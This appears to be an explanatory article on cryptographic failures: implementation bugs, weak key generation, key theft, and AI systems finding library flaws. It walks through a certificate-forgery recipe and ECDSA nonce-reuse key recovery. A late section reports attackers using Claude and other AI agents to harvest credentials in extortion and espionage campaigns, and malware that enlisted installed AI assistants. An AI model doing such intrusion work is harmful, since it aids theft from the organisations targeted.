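Breaking a P-256 signing key takes about 2^128 steps, but an attacker can skip them if the victim's software checks signatures incorrectly. In March 2026 an AI model found that wolfSSL, a TLS library common in small devices, accepted forged certificates that anyone could make almost instantly. The flaw was a missing comparison in the library's code, not a weakness in the elliptic curve.

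### What goes wrong in practice

Mistakes like this are much more common than mathematical breaks. In *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (2014), Lazar, Chen and colleagues sorted 269 vulnerabilities that a public database had labelled cryptographic between January 2011 and May 2014.

| What went wrong | Cases | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could guess keys or defeat weak encryption | 101 | Obsolete algorithms (37) |
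| The program exposed data without encrypting it | 79 | Sending it unencrypted (38) |
| The program didn't properly check whom it was talking to | 74 | Poor checks of certificates (42) |
| A side channel leaked secrets | 15 | Timing (10) |

Applications that misused cryptography accounted for 83% of the cases, and libraries for the other 17%. Only seven flaws were in the code for a primitive such as AES. Cryptanalysis mattered mainly in the 37 cases with obsolete algorithms, such as DES and MD5, which researchers had broken years before. If an AI system broke an algorithm, some programs would probably still use it a decade later.

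Newer figures for applications are no better. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) found that 88.1% of 936 open-source Java applications used cryptographic functions insecurely. Some of those findings were harmless, such as an old hash function used for something unrelated to security.

Flaws in libraries are rarer, but each one affects every program that relies on the library. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) studied 312 vulnerabilities that eight libraries reported between 2010 and 2020. Only 27.2% were cryptographic mistakes, while 37.2% were memory errors. The median flaw was exploitable for 4.18 years before a fix came out. A later version of the study, *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), attributes 27.5% of flaws to cryptographic design and implementation and a further 19.4% to side channels. Memory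 errors caused or worsened 48.4% of the flaws in libraries written in C and C++.

### Checks that accept forgeries

In February 2014 Apple disclosed a bug that had left iPhones and Macs vulnerable to server impersonation for more than a year. The program checked a server's signature in several steps, each followed by an instruction to jump to the end if the step had failed. Somebody had duplicated one of these instructions, probably by copying and pasting. The second copy had no condition attached, so the program always skipped the final check, and it reported success because no earlier step had failed. Lazar and colleagues point out that an optional compiler warning about unreachable code could have caught the mistake.

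The wolfSSL bug was less obvious. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. To check a signature, the verifier hashes the certificate to get a number z, then adds z/s copies of the curve's base point G to r/s copies of the certification authority's public point Q. The signature is valid if the first coordinate of the result is r. Anyone can construct r, s and z that pass this test, but a forger also needs a certificate that hashes to that z, and finding one is infeasible.

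wolfSSL let the forger set z to zero. A certificate states which algorithm signed it, and some algorithms, such as Ed25519, do their own hashing. If a forged certificate named Ed25519, wolfSSL skipped the hashing step and left z at zero. It then ran the ECDSA test anyway, because the authority's key was an ECDSA key. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes the forgery:

1. *Pick any number k and compute kQ.* The point Q is public.
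2. *Use the first coordinate of kQ as r, and set s = r/k.*
3. *Attach r and s to a certificate for any website.* The verifier computes r/s, which is k, so it arrives at kQ and finds the expected r.

The attacker does not need the authority's private key. In a description reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), wolfSSL warns more mildly of "reduced security" if the attacker knows the authority's public key, which is normally available to anyone. The flaw affected only copies of the library with EdDSA or ML-DSA also switched on. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation by 21 April.

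Botan, another library, treated a certificate as one of its trusted roots if the name and key identifier matched, when it should have compared the certificates themselves. Whoever makes a certificate can write anything in those fields, so an attacker could copy a real root's details, add the bank's web address and sign with his own key. Botan would then check the forged certificate against itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) traces the flaw to version 3.11.0, in which developers extended the certificate checks and relied on a function with a misleading name.

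### How Heartbleed leaked private keys

Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used library OpenSSL, became public in April 2014. TLS has a "heartbeat" message that tests whether a connection still works. One side sends some text and states its length, and the other side sends the text back. OpenSSL didn't compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single letter, claim it was 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory.

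The reply could include passwords or the server's private key, so Heartbleed could give an attacker the same powers as factoring the site's RSA key, without any mathematics. As many as 66% of websites were vulnerable, according to Blessing and colleagues. Lazar and colleagues' figures exclude Heartbleed because they cover only flaws labeled cryptographic, and Heartbleed was a missing length check.

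### Recovering an ECDSA key from a repeated nonce

ECDSA needs a fresh secret number k for every signature. If a signer uses the same k twice, anyone who sees both signatures can work out the private key.

The signer multiplies the base point G by k and uses the first coordinate of the result as r. If the private key is d and the hash of the message is z, the other half of the signature is

s = (z + r·d)/k

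All of this arithmetic wraps round at the number of points on the curve. Suppose that number is 101 and two signatures both have r = 62, which suggests that the signer reused k. The first has z = 20 and s = 60, and the second has z = 55 and s = 96. Multiplying both equations by k and subtracting one from the other removes d:

k = (z1 − z2)/(s1 − s2) = (20 − 55)/(60 − 96) = 35/36

Dividing by 36 is the same as multiplying by 87, because 36 × 87 leaves a remainder of 1. Since 35 × 87 leaves 15, k is 15. The first equation then gives the private key:

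d = (s1·k − z1)/r = (60 × 15 − 20)/62 = 880/62

Dividing 880 by 101 leaves a remainder of 72, and dividing by 62 modulo 101 is the same as multiplying by 44. Since 72 × 44 leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 101, the private key is 37.

The same steps take a fraction of a second on a full-size curve. In 2010 hackers noticed that Sony had signed PlayStation 3 software with the same k every time, and recovered the private key.

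An attacker can succeed even if k is only slightly predictable. In 2024 researchers found that PuTTY, a popular program for logging in to servers, always produced a k whose first nine bits were zero when using one type of key. An attacker could recover the private key from about 60 signatures, using the same family of lattice methods that attackers try against ML-KEM. Many programs now compute k from the private key and the message, which gives different messages different values without relying on a random-number generator.

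Symmetric ciphers can fail in a similar way. OpenSSL (2026) reported in its 9 June advisory that one way of calling AES in OCB mode ignored the supplied nonce, so every message under the same key used the same nonce. In some cases, an attacker who captured a single message could forge others. TLS doesn't use OCB, which limited the damage.

### How neural networks read power traces

A side channel leaks a secret through timing, power use or other physical behaviour. To sign with RSA, for example, a simple program raises a number to a secret exponent by working through the exponent in binary. It squares for every bit, and also multiplies if the bit is 1. If the exponent is 13 (1101 in binary), the program squares and multiplies for the first two bits, only squares for the third, and squares and multiplies for the fourth. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) explains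 that a person can read this pattern from a graph of an unprotected smart card's power use.

Programmers can write code that does the same operations whatever the secret is. But a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can undo this. GCVE (2024) lists a case in Botan's AES code where a compiler replaced a safe calculation with a branch that depended on secret data.

Even code that always takes the same time leaks a little through power. Chips use more energy when more bits switch, so adding 64 to 127 takes more than adding 64 to 64. The differences are small and noisy, which makes them a good target for machine learning. An attack on AES typically goes like this:

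1. *Practise on a similar device.* The attacker loads it with known keys and records its power use during thousands of encryptions.
2. *Train a network.* It learns to estimate one byte of an intermediate value from a power trace.
3. *Measure the target.* The attacker knows the message, so each of the 256 possible values of a key byte predicts a particular intermediate value. After enough traces, one key byte fits clearly better than the rest.

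The leak lets the attacker find each byte of the key separately. An AES-128 key has 16 bytes, so the attack takes only 16 × 256 = 4,096 comparisons per trace, whereas an exhaustive search may have to try all 2^128 keys.

The usual defence is masking, which splits each secret into random shares that individually reveal nothing. For example, a chip can store a secret 0 as two equal bits and a secret 1 as two different bits. The attacker then has to measure both bits and compare them, and because the measurements are noisy, this gets harder with every extra share. Neural networks help the attacker because they can learn which moments of a trace to combine.

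Such attacks have used machine learning since about 2010, and deep learning made them much more effective from 2016, according to Cloudflare. Finding a neural network that works against a particular target can still take weeks on a powerful cluster. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) cites an attack that recovered a 128-bit AES key from a protected device with one measurement, where older statistical methods need millions. In another case, researchers extracted keys from radio emissions at a distance of 25 metres, though only in a laboratory.

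### The claim that AI had broken Kyber

An early 2023 news story was headlined "AI Helps Crack NIST-Recommended Post-Quantum Encryption Algorithm". It was based on a paper in which Elena Dubrova, Kalle Ngo and Joel Gärtner attacked Kyber software on one small processor, an ARM Cortex-M4, by measuring its power use.

The software split its secrets into up to six shares. Training a network against six shares from scratch is hard, so the researchers copied part of a network that worked against five and extended it. The larger network could read a single bit of the secret message with over 99% accuracy. The message is 256 bits long, and both sides compute their shared key from it. At exactly 99% per bit, only about 8% of attempts would recover the whole message, but the attacker can repeat the measurement or try correcting a few bits.

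This was an impressive attack on heavily protected code, but it did not make the underlying lattice problem easier to solve. The attacker has to measure the target chip while it works, so someone who has only recorded a browser's encrypted traffic cannot use the attack. Cloudflare, which had already deployed Kyber worldwide, called the reporting "wildly inaccurate" but said it had no complaint about the paper.

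Side-channel attacks on Kyber have improved since then. Mothukuri and Parizi report that in 2025 researchers published one that needs only a single power trace, recorded while the device generates its key. This matters most for bank cards, passports and other devices that an attacker can get hold of.

KyberSlash, a flaw found without AI in late 2023, was more relevant to ordinary computers. Kyber's reference code divided a secret-dependent number by 3,329, and some processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. On a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap single-board computer, researchers recovered secret keys from these timings within minutes or hours. Developers fixed the flaw by replacing the division, without having to change the scheme itself.

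### What AI systems have found in libraries

On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL announced 12 vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the security company AISLE as saying that its AI system discovered all of them, and 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 catalogue numbers. The advisory, Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*, credits AISLE's researchers by name and doesn't mention AI. AISLE (2026) says its staff validated the system's findings, and they also wrote several of the fixes.

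OpenSSL rated 10 of the 12 flaws Low, one Moderate and one High. The High one was a memory error in the code that reads encrypted messages in the CMS format. The code copied a value from the message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. This happened before any authentication, so an attacker without a key could crash the program or perhaps run their own code on the machine. heise online's *OpenSSL* reports that CISA judged the flaw more severe, scoring it 9.8 out of 10. Two weeks later an engineer at another company, Pengutronix, noticed that the error also affected a second type of message, which AISLE's system had missed, and OpenSSL added it to the advisory.

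In one of the Low-severity flaws, OpenSSL's command-line tool signed only the first 16 MB of larger files when using ML-DSA or Ed25519, yet reported success. An attacker could change the rest of the file without breaking either algorithm, and the same tool would still accept the signature.

Claude models produced much of the rest. wolfSSL says that Claude Mythos Preview's findings led to eight catalogued vulnerabilities and an extra release of its library. The company was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with other models, including Claude Opus, and none of them had found these flaws. wolfSSL's account is stronger evidence than a claim from Anthropic alone, because wolfSSL had to fix the flaws. One flaw that Anthropic credits to Mythos Preview was in wolfSSL's code for ECCSI, a less common signature scheme. Because a range check was missing, the library accepted an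 all-zero signature for any message (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl*).

The table lists four of the most serious AI-found flaws.

| Library and flaw | Severity | Found by | Human role | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL: oversized value in an encrypted message | High | AISLE's system | AISLE's staff validated it | 44 |
| OpenSSL: use of memory after releasing it | High | Claude | The security firm Calif confirmed and reported it | 43 |
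| wolfSSL: forged ECDSA certificates | Critical | Claude | Anthropic's staff assessed it | 13 |
| Botan: certificates with a copied root name | Critical | Claude | An Anthropic researcher reproduced it | 10 |

The researcher who reported the Botan flaw told Botan's maintainer that "an LLM found this bug" and that he had validated it himself. His message, which appears in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, included a demonstration in which Botan accepted a forged certificate that OpenSSL rejected.

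Some news reports repeated the Kyber mistake. crypto.news' *Anthropic limits Claude Mythos rollout* described weaknesses in "widely used cryptographic standards such as TLS, AES GCM, and SSH", but the model had found bugs in particular programs that implement those standards. The distinction matters less for a device that nobody updates, because its bugs are as permanent as flaws in the standard.

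### What bug counts cannot show

A count of reported bugs depends on how hard people looked and what they chose to report. Blessing and colleagues' data for 2010 to 2020 has 153 entries for OpenSSL and one for BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of it, but that ratio doesn't measure the relative safety of the two. The details are also unreliable, since many entries list only one affected version of a program, usually because nobody checked the older ones.

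By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software of all kinds, not just cryptographic libraries (Anthropic (2026)). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2%. That rate may not apply to the rest, because Anthropic sends the findings that seem most serious for review first. Finding bugs has become much faster than repairing them, at least for now. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the candidates to maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of patches for 629.

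Of the dashboard's 13 public records for wolfSSL, six are memory errors and seven are mistakes in cryptographic logic, such as accepting a shortened authentication tag. AI systems are evidently finding not only generic programming errors, which automated tools have long been good at finding, but also errors specific to cryptography. These are only the records that Anthropic could publish by November, so the proportions may change.

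Nobody knows how many bugs remain. Overlap between independent searchers offers a rough clue, because they will keep finding the same bugs if few are left. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* reports that AISLE and Anthropic found the same flaw, one of seven that OpenSSL fixed in April. Three teams reported a different flaw within 13 days in March, according to OpenSSL's June advisory. This could mean that the easily found bugs are running out, or only that everybody uses similar tools. Either way, an attacker with the same tools could have found those flaws too.

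Severity ratings don't measure harm either. A critical flaw that nobody exploits before the patch does less damage than a moderate one that criminals use for years. The counts are also weak evidence of AI's ability in cryptanalysis. Forging wolfSSL's certificates required Claude to understand ECDSA, but not to make any progress on the discrete logarithm problem.

### Proving that code is correct

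Testing misses many of these bugs because nobody can test every input. Lazar and colleagues describe an error in password-hashing software that appeared only with characters outside plain English text. The standard tests used English letters and digits, so similar errors turned up repeatedly over two decades.

Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that a program gives the right answer for every input. In 2014 verification tools struggled with messages of varying length. By 2017 Firefox was using code from HACL*, a library whose developers prove that it matches its mathematical specification, stays within its own memory and doesn't branch on secrets. Chrome uses elliptic-curve arithmetic from Fiat-Crypto, an MIT project that generates code together with a proof that it is correct. The first KyberSlash flaw was found partly because engineers at the company Cryspen were writing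 a verified version of Kyber.

Researchers can also verify a protocol, which means proving that an attacker who controls the network can't defeat the exchange of messages. In 2023 a team modelled PQXDH, the post-quantum method that the messaging app Signal uses to start a conversation. They found that its specification didn't rule out mistaking one type of public key for another, a problem similar to the one in wolfSSL. Signal then revised the specification. For a newer component, Signal translates the program itself into a proof language and rechecks the proofs whenever the code changes.

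There are also reports of an AI-assisted security proof for Signal's protocol. AI could greatly speed up work on such proofs, which have taken specialists years to write. A proof's value depends on which version of the protocol and which attacker capabilities it covers, and whether it extends to the code on people's phones.

A protocol with a security proof can still be vulnerable if the proof's model omits something important. In 2005 researchers proved the security of the handshake that protects most Wi-Fi networks. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset its nonces and exposed its traffic. The proof was correct, but its model did not cover when a device installs the key.

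## How keys are generated, stored and stolen

A security proof for Wi-Fi or TLS assumes that the private key is random and that nobody else has it. An attacker who can guess, copy or borrow the key gets what a mathematical break would give him. People have made this possible at every stage of a key's life, from when a device generates it to when it should be deleted.

### Debian's predictable keys

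A program that generates an RSA key has to pick two primes that nobody can predict. It starts with unpredictable data and stretches it into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Anyone who knows the starting data can compute the same stream, and so the same primes.

In September 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux popular on servers, edited its copy of OpenSSL to silence a warning from a program that checks for memory errors. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that, after the edit, the function that fed unpredictable data to the random number generator still recorded how many bytes had arrived but ignored their values. Almost the only input that still varied was the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program, which usually had 32,768 possible values.

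That left 294,912 possible keys of each size across the different types of machine, according to *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017). This is about 2^18, so a 2,048-bit RSA key had 18 bits of security instead of 112. An attacker could generate all the key pairs in hours or days, then look up any public key in the list to find its private key. The attacker could then impersonate a website that used one of these keys, and could decrypt recorded traffic from connections that used the older RSA mode.

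Luciano Bello discovered the fault in May 2008. Fixing OpenSSL didn't strengthen the keys it had already made, including those that people had copied to unaffected machines. Weimer (2008) told users in Debian's advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, to recreate every key that the faulty versions had generated. Keys for DSA, an older relative of ECDSA, were unsafe if an affected machine had signed with them, even if it hadn't generated them, because predictable nonces reveal the key.

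### Routers that shared a prime

Two RSA keys are both easy to break if they have one prime in common. With the keys 143 and 187, for example, subtracting 143 from 187 gives 44. Dividing 143 by 44 leaves a remainder of 11, and 11 divides 44 exactly, so the greatest common divisor of the two keys is 11. Dividing each key by 11 then gives its other prime, so 143 is 11 × 13 and 187 is 11 × 17.

The same method, Euclid's algorithm, takes about 15 millionths of a second on two 1,024-bit keys. Nobody has publicly factored a properly generated key of that size.

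For *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) scanned the whole public internet and combined the results with an earlier collection to get 11 million different RSA keys. Comparing every pair would have taken 30 years, so they multiplied all the keys together and calculated the factors each key shared with the product of the others, using a tree of multiplications to avoid repeating work. The calculation took 1.3 hours on a rented computer, cost about $5, and revealed the private keys of 0.5% of the web servers that had responded. Repeated nonces also exposed the keys of about 1% of the servers that accept remote logins through SSH.

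Nearly all the vulnerable machines investigated were routers, firewalls and similar devices. These typically generate their keys when first switched on, before they have collected much unpredictable data. Two devices of the same model could therefore start in the same state and choose the same first prime. If something then differed, such as the time on their clocks, they chose different second primes, and the resulting keys looked unrelated.

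Heninger and colleagues traced the problem to products from 55 manufacturers and warned those manufacturers. In 2016 Hastings, Fried and Heninger measured the response in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*. They could still factor 313,000 of 81 million keys, or 0.37%, according to a summary in *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*. The problem has since shrunk. Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* found over 20,000 keys with a shared prime in a random sample of 10 million from 2015, and just over 1,200 in a sample of the same size from 2021. Most of the devices still at risk were models that earlier studies had reported.

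### ROCA: factorable keys from certified chips

The third failure came from a library that chose RSA primes of a special form based on powers of 65,537; the random numbers were not at fault. The library was on chips from the German company Infineon. Manufacturers put these chips in smartcards, laptops and identity cards.

A small example shows why this is dangerous. Every prime above 5 leaves one of eight remainders when divided by 30: 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29. Powers of 65,537 leave only 1, 17, 19 or 23. If a chip uses only primes with those four remainders, its public keys, each the product of two such primes, also leave one of the four. A public key with a remainder of 7 therefore can't have come from this chip, and an attacker trying to factor a key from the chip has only half as many primes to consider.

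Infineon's library did the same with a number hundreds of digits long in place of 30. That ruled out nearly all primes and left a recognizable pattern in every public key. An attacker can guess the remainder of one prime, then recover the whole prime with a lattice method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996.

*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) estimates that factoring an affected key costs at most $76 for 1,024 bits and about $40,000 for 2,048 bits. With 1,000 rented machines, factoring an affected 2,048-bit key would take at most 17 days, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017). The attacker needs only the public key, not physical access to the chip. At the prices of the RSA-260 record, factoring a properly generated 2,048-bit key would cost almost a trillion times as much as factoring an affected one.

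The affected chips had been on sale since at least 2012 and had passed two respected security certifications. Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be a hundred or a thousand times higher. They found the flaw by looking for statistical patterns in large numbers of keys, without taking apart a chip or its software.

Estonia had put the chips in its national identity cards, which citizens use to sign documents and vote. It blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and gave their holders new certificates. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that officials said they had no evidence of identity theft.

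Faults of this kind keep appearing. In *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys*, Böck (2024) mentions printers found in 2022 to generate primes so close together that a seventeenth-century method could factor their product.

### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

A securely generated key still has to stay secret for as long as anyone trusts it. Heartbleed and repeated nonces leaked keys while servers were using them. Attackers can also steal a key from wherever its owner stores it.

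When someone logs in to web email, the service gives the browser a token, a signed statement of who the user is, so the user doesn't need to enter a password for every page. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged such tokens with one of Microsoft's signing keys. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included industry experts. The review links the group to the Chinese state.

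Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Its business email service should have rejected those tokens but accepted them because of a software flaw. Anyone holding the key could therefore open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. The intruders entered the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

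Several ordinary controls would have prevented this or limited it. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped doing so altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm for keys that had grown too old. The Cyber Safety Review Board found better arrangements at Microsoft's competitors:

- Google records tokens in a database when it issues them, wherever it can, so its systems can reject a forged token even if the signature is perfect.
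- Amazon derives narrow signing keys, so that each signed request can authorise only one specific action.
- Oracle gives each customer a separate key pair, so a thief who steals one key reaches one customer.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. Microsoft revoked the key in late June, and the intruders almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to get back in, which suggests the revocation had worked.

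As far as is publicly known, nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the most likely source was a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. Microsoft soon realised it hadn't found a dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024. It also couldn't say when the intruders stole the key or whether they had taken others.

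Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including one in which the intruders had a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography. This was far-fetched, but studying the forged tokens couldn't have ruled it out, because a signature is equally valid whether the forger stole the private key or calculated it.

### DigiNotar and the misuse of a trusted signer

An attacker who can make a certification authority sign false statements doesn't need a website's key, because he can get a certificate for his own key.

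In the summer of 2011 an intruder issued fraudulent certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that all the major browsers trusted. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated for the Dutch government, counted 531 of them, for names including Google, Skype and the CIA. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

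DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware modules designed to prevent copying. The intruder apparently didn't try to copy the keys. He controlled the computers that sent the modules their instructions, and the modules had no way to check whether a request was legitimate, so he could use them to sign whatever he wanted.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but did not tell the public or browser makers. Because its records were incomplete, it missed the Google certificate. The fraud became known in late August, when an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser reported a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys Google's sites should use, so it rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists, and it was bankrupt within a month.

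Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. This makes a breach like DigiNotar's much easier to detect, but it would help less against someone who could break elliptic-curve signatures. A browser normally accepts a log's signed receipt without checking the log, and an attacker who could forge the authority's signature could probably forge the receipt too.

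### Replacing and retiring keys

Organisations are slow to replace compromised keys. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers every day for about six months after Debian's announcement. At the start, 751 of them used weak keys, and 30% of those still did almost six months later. After an earlier OpenSSL flaw, by contrast, administrators made most of the repairs within two weeks. Installing a patch takes one command, while replacing a key usually also requires a new certificate.

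Certification authorities kept certifying weak Debian keys long after the announcement. Draft rules from the CA/Browser Forum (2022), where authorities and browser makers agree on standards, still spelled out the duty to check for such keys 14 years after it. Revocation is also unreliable. Many browsers didn't consult the lists of revoked certificates, so an attacker with an old key and its certificate could keep using them after the owner had switched to new ones.

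Other systems never required such checks. Mail servers sign outgoing messages with a method called DKIM, and receivers look up the public key in the internet's address directory. secvuln.info's *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024) reports that 855 of 355,055 DKIM keys scanned came from the faulty Debian software. Anyone could have sent correctly signed email from addresses at Cisco, Oracle and other large companies. These companies probably set up DKIM in 2007, when it was new, and never changed the keys because the standard doesn't require it.

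One affected company, the Czech email provider Seznam, had a weak key that receivers would accept for as long as its public record remained in place. Seznam wrongly replied that nobody could forge messages with the key because the company no longer used it. To retire a signing key, the owner has to persuade everyone else to stop trusting it. If a key has been used to encrypt data, the owner also has to destroy every copy, because anyone who finds one can read any messages that an eavesdropper saved.

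### What AI-assisted attackers have taken

Attackers have begun to use AI for the laborious part of such thefts, which is searching a network for passwords, tokens and keys and finding out what each one opens. Companies described several cases in 2025 and 2026:

- *Extortion.* Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent collected login credentials and helped him get further into their networks.
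- *Poisoned software.* The same month, attackers inserted malicious code into Nx, a popular tool for building software. It gathered access tokens and private keys from developers' computers, and enlisted any AI assistants installed there in the search. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct stolen secrets.
- *Espionage.* In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state group. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, including extracting passwords and certificates and testing where they worked. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.
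- *Firewalls.* Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. They took files containing further credentials. When a target was well defended, they usually moved on to an easier one.

None of these attackers needed to break a cipher. Some got through the firewalls by using weak passwords, and the others found credentials that somebody had left accessible. AI mostly saved labour, which let a small number of people attack many targets.

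This evidence is limited because these companies sell AI or security services, and Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check. Anthropic also said that the credentials Claude listed as obtained sometimes did not work, so the attackers had to verify its results.

### A stolen key compared with a broken primitive

| | Stolen private key | Broken primitive |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | Everyone who relies on that key | Everyone who relies on the scheme |
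| Recorded traffic | Readable only if the key protected its secrecy | Readable wherever the scheme protected its secrecy |
| Cost to the attacker | A new intrusion for each key | One discovery, then a calculation for each key |
| Traces | Signs of an intrusion, if the victim keeps good logs | None until the attacker uses the key |
| Repair | Revoke the key and issue another | Replace the algorithm everywhere |

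A theft usually exposes one organisation, but that depends on what the key controls. Microsoft's key covered a service with customers all over the world, and DigiNotar's keys could be used to sign certificates for any website. Some breaks of a primitive would do less damage than either incident, at least at first. If factoring a 2,048-bit key cost $10 million, for example, an attacker would have to choose targets carefully.

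The biggest difference is that Microsoft could fix the problem by revoking one key and issuing another of the same type. If someone could easily factor RSA keys, the replacement would be as weak as the original. Every organisation would have to change algorithms while attackers could forge the signatures that normally protect software updates. Quantum Computing Report (2026), describing Cloudflare's plans for the arrival of quantum computers, adds that organisations would then need to replace passwords, access tokens and root certificates that might have leaked while the old algorithm was in use.

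Debian's fault and ROCA both let an attacker compute private keys from public ones at many organisations at once, as a broken primitive would. They were easier to repair than a broken primitive because good RSA keys remained available and nobody had to change algorithms, but the repair still took months or years.

Some defences work against both kinds of attack. Google's database would expose a forged token whether the attacker had stolen the key or calculated it, unless the attacker could also alter the database. But no such database can reveal that somebody has decrypted a copied message.

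### Do attackers avoid the cryptography?

John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers "very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even bad cryptography." He thinks AI's ability to find flaws in implementations is a much more immediate concern than new mathematics.

The Microsoft and DigiNotar cases support him, as do all four AI-assisted campaigns. DKIM is a good test of his remark about bad cryptography. Most DKIM keys are only 1,024 bits long, and experts have suspected for over 20 years that powerful attackers could factor keys of that size. Yet secvuln.info reports no known, publicly documented case of such an attack.

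Public records of attacks undercount cryptanalysis, though nobody can say by how much. An intelligence agency that factored a key would leave no trace on the victim's computers and would have good reason to keep the attack secret.

Attackers have also used cryptanalysis when it took little enough effort or the target was valuable enough, as the makers of Flame did. In 2011 Fox-IT found malware signed with several companies' certificates, all with 512-bit RSA keys, and concluded that someone had probably factored the keys. By then, a small group with ordinary computers could factor a key of that size.

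Strand's claim is mainly about prices. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost $37 quadrillion, so any burglary or bribe is cheaper. If the price fell to a few thousand dollars, most criminals would probably still exploit weak passwords and send deceptive emails, which costs almost nothing and is getting cheaper with AI. But attackers with valuable, well-defended targets would have a strong reason to switch to breaking keys.

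Login tokens would be an obvious first target. Services publish the public keys that verify their tokens because other programs need them. An attacker with an efficient way to break those keys could have forged tokens, as Storm-0558 did, but without first getting into Microsoft's network. The attacker could also have tried this against every other provider that used the same signature scheme.

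## How threat models set the attacker's cryptanalytic power

The designers of a login system have to decide whether to plan for an attacker who can compute private keys from public ones, years before anyone knows whether such an attacker will exist. They can't settle this with a proof, because no public-key scheme has been proven secure. They can assume that the cryptography is perfect, give the attacker a fixed amount of computing power, or leave a margin for unpublished attacks. Designers usually mix these approaches, and each one leaves out some way a system can fail.

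### Perfect cryptography

In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls the whole network but can't do any cryptanalysis. She can read, block, replay and alter messages, and can take part in the protocol under her own name. She learns nothing from a message encrypted for Bob unless she has his private key.

Such an attacker can still do a lot of damage. Suppose Alice encrypts a secret with Bob's public key and sends it with her name attached. To confirm receipt, Bob's software encrypts the secret with the public key of whoever is named on the message and sends it to that person. Zoe intercepts Alice's message, replaces Alice's name with her own and forwards it to Bob. Bob's software then sends Zoe the secret encrypted with her public key, so she can decrypt it.

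This attacker follows a few simple rules, so a computer can search for sequences of messages that defeat a protocol. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found such a sequence for a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had published in 1978, and a year later he showed that a program could find it.

Dolev and Yao's model can't represent an attack on the cryptography itself. For example, anyone who has raw RSA signatures on 2 and 3 can multiply them to get a signature on 6. In the model, those signatures don't help an attacker sign 6, so researchers could prove a system secure even though this trick defeats it. Modern tools let them add rules for such tricks, but only for the ones they know about.

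### An attacker with a fixed budget

A bounded attacker may attempt any calculation, including cryptanalysis, within a limit on the amount of work. When NIST asked for post-quantum schemes in 2016, it defined five such limits by comparison with ciphers and hash functions that people already trusted. In the table, a collision is a pair of inputs with the same hash.

| Category | At least as hard as | Classical gates, by NIST's 2016 estimate | Standards in this category |
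|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding an AES-128 key | 2^143 | ML-KEM-512 |
| 2 | Finding a SHA-256 collision | 2^146 | ML-DSA-44 |
| 3 | Finding an AES-192 key | 2^207 | ML-KEM-768, ML-DSA-65 |
| 4 | Finding a SHA-384 collision | 2^210 | None of these |
| 5 | Finding an AES-256 key | 2^272 | ML-KEM-1024, ML-DSA-87 |

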